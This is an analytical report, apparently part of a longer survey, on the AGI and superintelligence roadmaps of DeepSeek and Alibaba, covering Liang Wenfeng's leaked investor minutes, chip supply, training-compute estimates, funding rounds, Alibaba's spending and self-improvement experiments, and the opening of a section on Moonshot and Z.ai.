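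The exact wording is less trustworthy. Several versions circulate, and Sinocism, a newsletter on China, translated one that a Chinese company had compiled and lightly edited. A full Chinese text, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, has many apparent speech-recognition errors. In one exchange, an investor asks about catching up with "Office" and "MIS", which are most likely Anthropic's models Opus and Mythos. The Low Down, a newsletter that published part of the meeting in English, interprets "MIS" as DeepSeek's own training software. If the investor meant Opus and Mythos, Liang thought DeepSeek was fairly certain to match Opus but would not say the same of Mythos.

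### From chain of thought to robots

In the minutes, Liang argues that AI already outperforms people when it has complete instructions and complete context, meaning all the background a task requires, but that nobody can supply complete context. He gives the example of telling an employee to fetch a colleague, Xiao Wang. After two months in the job, the employee knows who Xiao Wang is and where to find him. Somebody has to explain this to an AI model every time, so the model can't replace the employee, however capable it is.

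His roadmap to AGI is a staircase on which each step uses the ones before it. Language models are at the bottom, and five more steps follow:

1. **Chain of thought.** The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This was the step of 2025, the year that began with DeepSeek's own reasoning model, R1. Liang thinks the method has taken AI past the best humans in olympiad mathematics and programming, and that it stopped there without reaching AGI.
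2. **Agents.** The model carries out a task through a long series of actions. This is the step of 2026. Liang expects agents to solve every problem within their reach and then stall as well, because they still can't learn a job.
3. **Continual learning.** The model keeps learning from experience, as the new employee does in two months. Liang admitted that nobody in the world had a method that worked. DeepSeek had promising ideas and had not got any of them to work.
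4. **Self-iteration.** A model that learns continually could do everything people can do, including the research for its own successor. Liang calls this the "singularity" out of habit, but he expects a long and gradual change that speeds up as AI contributes more to the research.
5. **Embodied AI.** Robots do housework and look after the elderly.

Robots come last because Liang wants the self-improving models to design them. Developing them by hand now would take a great deal of data and labour, and he would rather not make his staff work overtime. In The Low Down's translation, Liang confusingly plans to solve continual learning first and "general intelligence" afterwards, as if AGI were one more item on the list. The Chinese text has the same phrase, but the accompanying description matches what he says about robots elsewhere in the meeting, so he almost certainly said "embodied intelligence".

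When an investor asked Liang what he wanted AGI to do, he replied that until there are robots, it should build the next version of the model. This is a more demanding idea of AGI than Graylin heard from Chinese labs in Shanghai, which described AI smart enough to do human work. It includes the self-improvement that Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, reserves for superintelligence. Liang and Wu are therefore describing much the same goal, though a reader who searches Liang's remarks for the word "superintelligence" could easily conclude that his goal is modest.

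Liang already judges DeepSeek's models partly by whether they help its own researchers. He said the next model should first of all be useful to them, because that would help them build the one after it sooner, and this was the fastest way to AGI. Usefulness to customers would be a welcome addition. He admitted that this was an odd way to think about a product. For now the models only assist people, but he was certain that DeepSeek needed AI's help to build AGI. The same reasoning may explain why he put general-purpose agents first, starting with coding, and ranked agents for finance or medicine lower.

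Liang says the search for continual learning takes few chips but needs many people thinking about the problem, and he compares it to a lucky dip that anyone may try. Chips go to building models and to experiments on their efficiency. This is a convenient view for a lab that is short of chips, and it is probably only partly right. An idea for continual learning may take little computing power to develop and try on a small model, but DeepSeek would still need to test it on a large one.

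### What DeepSeek leaves out

Liang excludes several popular fields because he thinks they do not raise the upper limit of intelligence. DeepSeek will not work on video generation, 3D or world models (models that simulate an environment to predict what happens next), though he finds the term "world model" vague and limits his judgment of that field to the present stage. He rules out video generation even though he calls it a good business. He says that large and small companies rushed into it after OpenAI showed its Sora model, and that the small ones later dropped it.

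His position on multimodality, the ability to handle images and sound as well as text, is less clear. In the 2024 interview he named it as one of DeepSeek's three bets, alongside natural language and the combination of mathematics and code, and he told ChinaTalk's source that it "might also be a requirement for AGI". In the minutes he describes it as only a component, like web search. He says a model without it can't do some tasks, but researchers can still work out the right training methods on text. DeepSeek has to add it eventually and plans to do so in later versions of V4, the model it released in the spring of 2026.

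The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because multimodality can be necessary for AGI without being the next thing to work on, and robots would need vision to do housework. But the emphasis has clearly shifted, and the 2024 interview supports the claim that DeepSeek regards multimodality as a prerequisite for AGI more than the minutes do.

### What Liang says about chips

Liang traces almost every difference between DeepSeek and the American labs to computing power. Even the difference in talent comes from it, he argues, since researchers with fewer chips run fewer experiments and learn less. Zhang gives the main figures from the minutes:

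- DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of it delivered in the previous two months.
- It trailed the leading American companies by about 12 to 18 months and had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. It hoped to cut the lag to three to six months.
- The largest models in the world had roughly 800 billion active parameters, and the most advanced Chinese ones had tens of billions.

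The lag is the least certain of these figures. In the full Chinese text, Liang gives it as 12 months, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12, and finally rounds it all to two years. He calls the whole comparison a "narrative", which seems fair. The comparison also doesn't measure efficiency alone, because a lab that arrives a year later can use methods that others have published in the meantime. Liang himself says that being behind gives DeepSeek time to find cleverer methods. The fourfold handicap he described in 2024 and the one-twentieth figure he gave in 2026 can therefore both be true.

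Liang's chip count is lower than an older estimate. When ChinaTalk published the 2024 interview, it reported chip analyst Dylan Patel's guess that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips. Hopper chips include the weaker H20, and 50,000 H20s would match only about 7,600 H100s in arithmetic speed, so Patel's count doesn't rule out Liang's. Liang also had a reason to give a low number, since he was asking investors for money to buy more chips.

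He wanted to buy as many chips as he could. He said DeepSeek had no plan for how fast to spend, and he would be delighted if it could turn all the new money into chips within six months. He didn't expect to manage it. Chips were hard to find and expensive, and he would consider spending 20 billion yuan on them in 2026 a superb result for his purchasing department.

Nearly all the coming deliveries were from Nvidia. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, against well over 100,000 for the big internet companies. Liang estimated that four of them equaled one current Nvidia chip, so the allotment was equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. This agrees with the research group Epoch AI's estimate that an Ascend 950 delivers roughly half the performance of an H100. By either measure, the Huawei chips equal 8,000 or 9,000 H100s, over 40% of what DeepSeek already had. Liang nevertheless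 called the amount not very significant. He was buying the chips mainly to help Huawei improve its software, and he expected to show within a year that the software was no longer an obstacle. DeepSeek writes much of its low-level code in a programming language called TileLang, which makes it easier to move from Nvidia's chips to others but reduces performance by 1% or 2%. Huawei's limited production would probably take several years to fix.

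Another reason Liang gave for needing Huawei less than the internet giants did was that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". *The DeepSeek Thesis*, ChinaTalk's August analysis of the minutes, highlights this remark. Liang did not explain which rules he meant. They could be the American export controls or Beijing's pressure on companies to avoid Nvidia. Like the rest of the minutes, the remark is unconfirmed.

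He also said that DeepSeek builds all its own clusters. If so, the November 2026 US rule on remote access should hurt DeepSeek less than it hurts labs that rent chips abroad.

### Could DeepSeek train a model with 800 billion active parameters?

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model as large as the largest American ones, even if it spent the whole 50 billion yuan of its first funding round on computing power. The formula for training costs from the previous section makes it possible to check this. He did not mention an amount of training data, so assume 20 trillion tokens:

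6 × (8 × 10^11 active parameters) × (2 × 10^13 tokens) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

Assume also that DeepSeek's chips are equal to 20,000 H100s and that each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Together they perform 8 × 10^18 a second:

9.6 × 10^25 ÷ 8 × 10^18 = 1.2 × 10^7 seconds, or about 139 days

If DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic and got a third of the rated speed, as in the previous section's example, the run would take about 84 days. But "H-series" could also include the H20, which does arithmetic nearly seven times more slowly than an H100, and 20,000 H20s would need about two and a half years.

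The same calculation for smaller models helps explain DeepSeek's plans. Liang says its current models have around 50 billion active parameters and wants to go to about 150 billion next. The last column of the table assumes the final run is a fifth of all research computing.

| Active parameters | Operations in the final run | Final run on 20,000 H100s | Final run on 20,000 H20s | Whole project on 20,000 H100s |
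|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 6 × 10^24 | 9 days | 2 months | 6 weeks |
| 150 billion | 1.8 × 10^25 | 26 days | 6 months | 4 months |
| 800 billion | 9.6 × 10^25 | 139 days | 2.5 years | 1.9 years |

DeepSeek could probably complete the final training run of an 800-billion-parameter model if its chips are closer to H100s than to H20s, but the run would take up almost all of its computing power for 139 days. That estimate excludes earlier experiments, failed runs, and the reinforcement learning that follows, which has become a large part of training agents. If the final run took up 22.6% of research computing, as at MiniMax, the whole project would occupy all of DeepSeek's chips for about 1.7 years. At Z.ai's 12.3%, it would take about 3.1 years.

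Serving customers would also be a problem. A model with 800 billion active parameters needs 16 times as much arithmetic per token as one with 50 billion, so the same chips could handle only about a sixteenth as many requests. Liang seems to have had this in mind when he said that even if DeepSeek could get the chips, it couldn't afford to use them.

Liang's claim is too strong if it refers to the final run alone. That run would cost about $210 million at the recent rental price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, assuming a B300 does slightly more than twice the work of an H100. DeepSeek's first round raised $7.4 billion. Liang's own estimate that training alone would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 200,000 of Huawei's, also suggests the claim is too strong. Divided among 50,000 chips, the money raised comes to about $148,000 each, enough to rent a B300 for more than two years.

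Elsewhere in the minutes, Liang makes a weaker claim, which the arithmetic does support. He says DeepSeek could force its way through such a training run but couldn't do enough research beforehand. It would be committing all its resources to a model whose design it had hardly tested at smaller sizes, so it makes sense to run more experiments with tens of billions of active parameters before moving to 150 billion. He hoped to begin training a model of that size at the end of 2026 at the earliest.

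Liang said DeepSeek based the size of its current models on what its chips could train, not on a belief that this size was enough. He saw no upper limit to the gains from larger models, and thought any talk of reaching one applied to Silicon Valley, since Chinese labs had never come close. He described DeepSeek's well-known efficiency as partly a means of training larger models. He also wanted fewer competitors, saying that the United States concentrates its resources in about three labs while China spreads a smaller supply over far too many.

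### Products and customers

Liang told the investors that the AGI goal gives DeepSeek an advantage over companies that only want to serve customers, because it attracts good people and gets them to work together. Since he benefits from stating this goal, what DeepSeek has neglected is better evidence of its commitment than his statements are.

DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, when R1 brought it a flood of users over the Chinese New Year holiday. An ordinary internet company would have spent heavily to keep them, but Liang says he passed up the chance because consumer products were sesame seeds and AGI was the watermelon. At one point, DeepSeek no longer wanted to maintain its service for these users, but they refused to leave. ChinaTalk adds that the company deliberately left many existing products unimproved. Liang describes the API, which other companies pay to use so that their software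 can run on DeepSeek's models, as a by-product that a few people look after, with no sales staff or customer service.

DeepSeek also keeps its prices low, setting them to recover the cost of new equipment in ten months. Liang thinks doubling them would nearly double the company's income, since customers would still buy almost as many tokens. Instead, DeepSeek once cut a model's price to a quarter of its previous level, and his staff cheered. He calls this attitude "restraint", a word that Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, finds unusual for a technology founder. This restraint is partly a business strategy, because low prices leave little profit for anyone who downloads DeepSeek's free models and tries to undercut it. Liang also believes that a company that wants a smaller share of AI profits will beat one that wants a larger share.

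Staff time also goes mostly to research. Liang wants assigned work to take up no more than half of anybody's time, leaving researchers the rest for their own ideas. Half of his core researchers were preparing training data, though, which he regards as the main job at this stage. The best evidence of DeepSeek's priorities would be how it divides its chips between experiments and paying customers, but nobody outside the company knows this, and the minutes don't help much. Liang says that demand limits his sales more than computing power does. If he is right, DeepSeek has not yet had to turn many customers away to save chips for research.

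His fallback, if AI progress stopped, is to put everything into selling access to DeepSeek's models, which he thought could support a listed company. He expected as much as several hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026 and estimated that a billion would cover all of the company's costs. When one investor compared DeepSeek to Bell Labs, the old research arm of the American telephone monopoly, he replied that DeepSeek is a company and has to survive. This is consistent with the AGI goal, because he would give that goal up if progress stopped, not because applications looked profitable.

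### Investors and the state

The biggest change since 2024 is that DeepSeek now accepts outside investment. Its first funding round, in the spring of 2026, raised more than 50 billion yuan from investors including Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a state fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. Liang himself put in 20 billion yuan, about 40% of the total and more than anyone else (Zhang's figures), which suggests that his talk of AGI is not just a way to attract investors.

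Liang wanted the money for chips and for keeping his staff. In 2024 he had said money was no problem, but in 2026 he blamed the gap with America on lower investment as well as the shortage of chips. The funding round let him give employees valuable stock options. He calls the stability of his team DeepSeek's only core interest, and said that as long as nobody left, DeepSeek was bound to reach AGI sooner or later.

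The second round was twice as large. DeepSeek restarted it in August, after the pause over the leak, planning to raise 50 billion yuan. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) reports that the company raised between 100 and 105.5 billion yuan, at a valuation of about 615.5 billion. Tencent and CATL were again the largest outside investors, and the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom joined them.

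Investors like these would normally push a company toward products, but they have little formal power to do so at DeepSeek. According to IT之家, Liang still holds about 67% of the company. The new investors own shares in a partnership that owns part of DeepSeek. This entitles them to a share of any profits, but Liang controls the partnership through his 99% stake in the firm that manages it.

The state's investment seems at odds with Liang's statement in the minutes that the government "won't give me a single cent", but doesn't strictly contradict it, since an investment is not a gift. ChinaTalk thinks Liang wanted to assure his audience that he would manage the finances soundly, and points out that Beijing could put pressure on a company like DeepSeek whether or not it owned any of it. There is no sign so far that state investment has changed DeepSeek's research.

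The two funding rounds make Liang's claims about chips easier to test. DeepSeek has raised more than 150 billion yuan, three times the sum he said would not pay for an 800-billion model. If its models stay far smaller than the American ones over the next year or two, lack of chips will be a much better explanation than lack of money.

### After the leak

DeepSeek's main publication since the summer closely fits the roadmap. The September paper, which has more than 130 authors, including Liang, describes DSec, a platform for training agents. Agents learn by practising in sandboxes, sealed-off computer environments where they can run programs and make mistakes without doing harm. DSec provides about 3 million sandboxes a day, with more than 380,000 running at once at peak times, according to *#梁文鋒 新聞*, the running coverage of Liang on the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網. DeepSeek was therefore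 putting serious engineering into agents, the step that Liang had assigned to 2026.

The news from November fits less well. 钛媒体's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* describes Liang as a former recluse who used to concentrate on models and now spends his time looking at outside projects. 李 (2026) reported on December 1, in *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制*, that DeepSeek and Moonshot were both starting to change their approach. The same day, 鉅亨網 relayed mainland press reports that Liang had begun recruiting for embodied AI in mid-November and considered it an important path to AGI.

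In May, embodied AI was the last step of the roadmap, and self-improving models were supposed to make it easy. DeepSeek has not announced a solution to continual learning, so the recruiting seems early. Liang may just be preparing, since he told the investors that DeepSeek would probably end up working on embodied AI, and with 150 billion yuan he can afford a small robotics team. He may also have changed his mind about the order of the steps, as he seems to have done with multimodality. Moving scarce chips from language models to robots before continual learning worked would be a much bigger change, and none of the reports suggest that he has done so.

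## Alibaba: a public plan for superintelligence inside a cloud business

On September 24, 2025, Eddie Wu opened the Apsara Conference in Hangzhou, Alibaba Cloud's annual trade show, with a speech on Alibaba's roadmap to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Wu heads both the Alibaba group and its cloud division, so his audience included customers and shareholders. Liang Wenfeng, by contrast, described DeepSeek's roadmap to investors in a closed meeting, and somebody leaked it.

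### The three stages

According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, Wu said AGI "now appears inevitable" and expected it to free people from 80% of routine work. But he called AGI only a beginning and expected ASI to follow, creating "super scientists" who could work on medicine, clean energy and interstellar travel.

Wu divided the route to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, models learn from people. The internet had put most human knowledge into text, and models trained on that text learned to converse and then to reason in several steps. In the second, which he thought had already begun, models use tools to carry out tasks that people set. Agents still mostly handled short, standardised jobs. Wu thought better coding would help them most, because an agent that writes and tests its own software can make whatever tool a job needs. He called coding a necessary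 step towards AGI.

In the third stage, models surpass people by improving themselves, and Wu thought this required raw data from the physical world. AI had advanced fastest in mathematics, coding and writing, where people created the subject matter and recorded it as text. A model's information about most other things is limited to what people chose to write down. Wu gave the example of a car company planning next year's car. An AI that reads customer surveys gets second-hand information, but he argued that one with all the data from the vehicles could design a better car than any committee. He compared this to self-driving software, which moved from hand-written rules to learning directly from sensor data.

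Wu said that with such data, models could learn from every interaction and eventually build their own training systems and redesign their own architecture. This is close to Liang's combination of continual learning and self-iteration, but Liang wants models to improve themselves before they design robots, while Wu wants AI to be working in factories and vehicles before it can surpass people.

Wu's argument is more convincing for cars than for AI research. A system can exceed human ability without physical data if it has another way to check whether it has succeeded, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did by playing Go against itself. Much AI research also happens on computers, where a model can run an experiment and read the result. A model might therefore learn to build better models well before it learns to build better cars.

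### Why the speech surprised people

In *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, Afra called the speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted ASI. Liang had talked about AGI since 2023, but he ran a small lab funded by a hedge fund. The heads of China's internet giants usually promised to help thousands of industries and rarely mentioned machines surpassing people.

Afra traces this caution partly to 2020, when Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. The authorities stopped the share sale of Alibaba's affiliate Ant, then began a campaign against large internet companies. Executives learned to emphasise compliance and stability. Wu was known for saying little in public, and his first Apsara appearance since taking over had come only a year earlier, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence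 at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025).

The speech was weaker evidence about the rest of the industry. Afra had just spent five weeks among Chinese AI start-ups and found that the founders were mostly watching Silicon Valley, ready to copy the next breakthrough. Afra saw a gap between how often people in the industry mentioned AGI and how many believed in it.

ChinaTalk's editor, who introduced Afra's essay, thought Wu seemed sincere but doubted that his beliefs were the reason for the speech. Alibaba's share price had jumped on its cloud growth and spending plans, and investors were rewarding companies that would profit if AI became very powerful. Forrester's *Alibaba Cloud’s Path To AI Native*, written by market analysts who attended the conference, treats ASI as a possibly distant goal and concentrates on practical cloud products.

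### The business plan in the same speech

The first of Wu's two commercial predictions was that large models would become the next operating system, with agents as the new software and ordinary language as the programming language. Alibaba would publish its Qwen models so that developers everywhere would build on them, as phone makers build on Google's Android.

The second was that a "super AI cloud" would become the next computer. Models would run in enormous data centres, and perhaps only five or six companies in the world could afford to operate at that scale. Wu intended Alibaba to be one of them. It was investing 380 billion yuan in AI infrastructure over three years and would add more. He also expected the energy use of Alibaba Cloud's data centres to rise tenfold by 2032. The transcript and TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) both give 2022 as the starting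 point, so the forecast implies growth of about 26% a year. That is fast for energy use but much slower than the growth in the number of tokens models process, which Wu said doubles every two or three months.

Wu suggested that each person might one day have the equivalent of 100 AI chips working for them. Alibaba rents out chips, so it would benefit from that demand. He also said that investment on this scale would help bring about ASI.

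The sales pitch and the research plan overlap most in the argument about physical data. If superintelligence has to learn from factories and vehicles, a company with thousands of industrial customers has an advantage over a pure research lab, and signing up more of them counts as progress towards ASI. Both claims hold only if the customers share their data. A carmaker may rent Alibaba's chips but refuse to let Qwen train on the data its cars record.

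Wu's description of AGI also became less demanding within weeks. In September, he described AGI as still to come, and the second of his three stages meant agents that use tools. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that November, he presented AGI as the second stage and as a present reality, according to *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025). If that report is accurate, Wu had moved the label "AGI" to products that Alibaba already sold, leaving ASI as the only goal in the plan that nobody had reached.

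Alibaba's actions since the speech help show how seriously it takes that goal. If ASI is mainly a way to sell cloud services, Alibaba should put customers ahead of research when chips run short. But if ASI is a research goal, Alibaba should fund work that few customers have asked for and continue that work even at a loss.

### Lin Junyang at AGI-Next

The best evidence on who got the chips came from Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Qwen, at a meeting in Beijing on January 10, 2026, less than four months after Wu's speech. Tsinghua University and Z.ai held the meeting, called AGI-Next. Lin, Z.ai founder Tang Jie and Moonshot founder Yang Zhilin each gave a talk. Lin and Tang then joined a panel with Yao Shunyu of Tencent and the computer scientist Yang Qiang.

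The moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin called this a dangerous question because speakers at such events are not supposed to be discouraging. He then said that American computing power might exceed "ours by one to two orders of magnitude", or 10 to 100 times, and contrasted the American labs' research with the deliveries that used up most of Alibaba's compute. He estimated the chance at 20% only when the moderator pressed him for a number.

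It isn't clear whether "ours" meant China's computing power or Alibaba's. His range is closer to the gap in research spending between OpenAI and Z.ai than to the roughly fivefold national gap in the survey by Pilz and colleagues.

In ChinaTalk's translation, Lin also saw some advantage in being poor. He thought rich labs wasted chips on training runs that turned out to be useless, while poor ones had to design their algorithms and computing systems together. He thought the next step would be to design the model and the chip together. Alibaba had missed a chance to do this in 2021. Its chip team needed three years to produce a chip, and asked him whether models would still use the Transformer, the standard design for language models, by then. Lin replied that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. The Transformer was still standard in 2026, and he regretted not having pushed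 the chip team harder.

He also attributed the low odds to culture. Wealthy Americans had backed early electric cars that leaked and sometimes killed people, and he believed wealthy Chinese investors would have chosen something safer. He thought younger Chinese researchers were becoming more willing to take risks.

Lin's idea of AGI was more practical than Wu's. He said that what people now call AGI is really about rare problems, ones for which a user has searched everywhere and found no help. But he shared Wu's interest in the physical world. He said AI could not transform drug development while people still had to run the laboratory experiments, and he hoped AI would eventually direct robots to run them.

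Lin's account of deliveries is strong evidence that Alibaba put customers first. He had no obvious reason to embarrass his employer, and Tang treated the problem as common knowledge, remarking that Lin was still tied up with delivery work. But the account doesn't show that Alibaba lacked a research goal, since a lab without one would hardly have complained about the chips it couldn't use for research.

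### The Qwen team and its models in 2026

Lin announced in March 2026 that he was stepping down. That month Alibaba also created a division called Alibaba Token Hub, which 王 (2026) describes in *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* as a turn towards selling tokens. Less than a month later Wu set up a technology committee for the whole group and made himself its head. 每日新闻摘录's *阿里AI大集权，为什么是吴泳铭？* (2026) contrasts this with Tencent and ByteDance, which had put the researchers Yao and Wu Yonghui, respectively, in charge of AI.

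北京商报's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026) reports that Liu Dayiheng, the new public face of the Qwen language models, gave sales figures at the Apsara Conference in September 2026. He said that in the two months after its release, Alibaba's largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, had earned 8.5 times as much from users as the previous one, and that users had consumed 12 times as many tokens.

The division's priorities changed quickly too. According to 王, Alibaba began 2026 by spending heavily to attract users to its Qwen app, then turned to selling tokens, then narrowed its AI work to a few valuable areas such as office software, and by the third quarter was emphasising its own chips. Researchers can keep a long-term goal through such changes, but they have to continue justifying their work to managers whose immediate targets have changed.

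Alibaba has also withheld the parameters of some of its best models. On the day Wu promised an "Android" for AI, the company introduced Qwen3-Max, then its largest model. Alibaba offered it through its own chatbot and cloud service without publishing its parameters, although Geopolitechs calls it open-source. It had done the same with Qwen2.5-Max. The smaller models remain open. By September 2026, Alibaba had published more than 460 Qwen models, which developers had downloaded over 3 billion times (李, *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, 2026). Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, ran one with 27 billion parameters on his laptop, whereas Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion (SiliconANGLE, *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters*, 2026).

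Closing the largest models makes commercial sense because customers have to pay Alibaba to use them, while the free ones bring developers into its system. The decision is weaker evidence of Alibaba's research goal, since OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their best models closed and are still trying to build AGI.

### From superintelligence to a commodity

When Wu returned to Apsara on September 22, 2026, he talked instead about how much thinking machines would do. He estimated that they did less than 3% as much as people and predicted that they would eventually do 1,000 times as much, so machine thinking could grow more than 30,000-fold. Thinking has no agreed unit, so the figure can only suggest a large market. Wu expected machines to end up doing 99.9% of cognitive work, as he said they already did of physical work (Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold*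 (2026)). He also expected expert thinking to become a commodity like electricity. He admitted that the defining products of this era did not exist yet and compared AI coding to the first electric lights.

北京商报 contrasted the 2025 speech, which was about superintelligence, with the 2026 speech, which was about intelligence as a commodity. The chairman, Joe Tsai, encouraged this reading when he spoke in the company's press release of "guiding AI from technological breakthroughs toward value creation" (Media OutReach Newswire's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026)).

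ASI remained part of the plan, though. 李 reports that Wu named recursive self-improvement as the specific path to superintelligence. In this process, a model finds its own weaknesses and designs the experiments to correct them. Alibaba was already training Qwen 4 and planned to expand later versions to between 5 and 10 trillion parameters. It gave progress towards ASI as one reason. The trade site IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026) describes higher intelligence and faster self-improvement as Qwen's most important goal, though its wording may come from Alibaba.

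The company also presented an experiment in which Qwen3.8-Max ran for more than a month without human involvement. The model set up training procedures, produced training data, ran experiments and diagnosed its own faults, completing 33 useful cycles. The updated model's score on a set of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45. In another experiment, the model worked for over 60 hours on part of a chip design and reduced its area by 42%.

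This is the best evidence that ASI is a research goal at Alibaba, because a month of experiments on a 2.4-trillion-parameter model uses chips that could have served customers. The results are less dramatic than the phrase "recursive self-improvement" suggests. Alibaba credits the higher score to the automated cycles and other training techniques, so outsiders cannot tell how much the model contributed. The model was also improving its own training, not designing a successor that would then design another. The score of 45 was not near the top for long, if it ever was, since Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 in November.

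The experiments ran entirely on computers. Alibaba began working on self-improvement without the data from vehicles and factories that Wu had called essential a year earlier, perhaps because AI research doesn't need it. Competition may also have hurried the company. That June, *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers as trying to close the gap in self-improving AI after Anthropic reported progress with its Mythos model. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

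### What Alibaba spends

Alibaba published its results for July to September 2026 on November 19. 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, gives the main figures.

| July to September 2026 | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Revenue of AI cloud and computing services | 61.0 |
| AI products' share of that revenue | 17.9 |
| Adjusted profit of AI cloud and computing services | 8.8 |
| Revenue of AI labs and applications | 4.4 |
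| Adjusted loss of AI labs and applications | 10.5 |
| Capital expenditure | 50.5 |
| Free cash outflow | 34.5 |

In one quarter, Alibaba invested about as much as DeepSeek raised in its first funding round. That investment and the previous quarter's 67.8 billion yuan add up to 31% of what Wu had planned to spend over three years. A year earlier, Alibaba was losing 35 billion yuan a quarter in a food delivery price war (王).

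The division that contains the Qwen lab lost more than the cloud division earned. Its loss had tripled in a year, and it spent more than three yuan for each yuan of revenue. A company that only wanted to rent out computing power could have avoided much of this loss by hosting other developers' models. But the division also includes the Qwen app and office software, and Alibaba attributes part of the increase in the loss to the cost of running the app. The accounts don't separate spending on better models from spending to attract users.

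The cloud figures suggest that Alibaba was prioritising customers. Revenue from outside customers grew by 64%, faster than the division's total of 53%, so sales to Alibaba's own businesses, including Qwen, must have grown more slowly. Internal prices and the needs of the shopping sites also affect these growth rates, but the comparison gives no sign that the lab was taking chips away from paying customers.

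To help pay for all this, Alibaba sold new shares worth HK$80 billion, about $10.2 billion, in August 2026 (Insider Monkey's *Alibaba (BABA) Bets $10 Billion on AI*). It promised to spend all of it on AI, mostly on infrastructure. The money would cover roughly one quarter's capital expenditure at the spring's rate. Wu told investors that spending would peak in 2027 and early 2028, that cash flow would turn positive in the second half of 2028, and that money invested in AI computing should come back within three years. He was treating data centres as a business with a predictable return, which would be much harder to do with a gamble on superintelligence.

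### Its own chips, and Malaysia

Alibaba designs AI chips through a subsidiary, T-Head, and had used them to train smaller models since early 2025. In November 2026 it announced that it was training its next-generation Qwen model on them (Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026)). 王 calls this a milestone, because Chinese labs had usually trained on foreign chips and used domestic ones for inference. Alibaba did not say how much of the training runs on its own chips. But it can now develop models and chips together, an opportunity Lin regretted missing.

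The formula for training costs gives an idea of whether a much larger Qwen is realistic. Reuters also reported the plan for 5 to 10 trillion parameters (Reuters' *Alibaba plans AI model with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters* (2026)), but these are total parameters, and the cost depends on how many are active. Suppose a model with 10 trillion uses 4% of them for each token, or 400 billion, and trains on 20 trillion tokens:

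6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations

This would take the 20,000 H100s assumed for DeepSeek about 69 days. 李 puts Alibaba's new cluster of T-Head's Zhenwu M890 chips on the scale of 100,000. If each chip did a fifth as much useful work as an H100, the full cluster would also take 69 days. Experiments would multiply the total several times, and customers want those chips too. The plan is ambitious but not absurd, and it depends heavily on the next chip, the V900, which Alibaba says is three times as powerful and should enter mass production in early 2027.

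Until then, Alibaba needs Nvidia's chips, and the best of them are abroad. ChinaTalk's editor noted in 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance mostly wanted to use Nvidia chips outside China, because Huawei could not make enough. Besides the chips that Speedmatrix reportedly operated for it in Johor, Alibaba has its own data centres in Malaysia and announced expansions there at the 2025 and 2026 conferences. Serving Malaysian customers would be reason enough to build these data centres, so they are not evidence that Alibaba trains Qwen there.

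The US rule on remote access took effect on November 19, the day Alibaba reported its results. Wu told investors that new export rules would affect the next year's products and services and that supply was uncertain. He lowered the forecast for cloud growth from 50% to between 30% and 45%. He also said Alibaba might reduce its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 (roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors), which he had set two months earlier.

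Wu was more optimistic about chips made in China, which he said were "developing faster than we expected" (Yicai Global, *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*, 2026). He expected them to become the main source of growth in cloud revenue. He also expected more capacity in 2027 and 2028 to make the pace of new models "more controllable".

He kept the goal of more than $100 billion a year in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030 (饶). If Alibaba builds less than planned and still has to meet that goal, the Qwen researchers will find it even harder to get chips than Lin did.

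## Moonshot and Z.ai: start-ups that aim for AGI with limited computing power

Alibaba also rents chips to Moonshot AI, a start-up that competes with its Qwen lab and in which it is one of the largest investors. Moonshot reportedly used those chips to build Kimi K3, and in July 2026 that model overtook Alibaba's own on important tests. Moonshot's closest rival among the start-ups is Z.ai. Both companies are based in Beijing and say they aim to build AGI, and neither has an older business to fund it.

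Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, supervised Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, when Yang was a student at Tsinghua University. InternetUA's *Китайський ШІ-тигр* (2026) quotes a 2014 scholarship reference in which Tang called Yang the most talented student he had met in recent years.

### Yang Zhilin on AGI and products

In February 2024, when Moonshot was about a year old, the Chinese publication Overseas Unicorn asked Yang in an interview whether an AI company should present itself as pursuing AGI or as building a hugely popular app. Yang replied that for Moonshot, AGI and products were "both goals in themselves", according to ChinaTalk's translation, *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*.

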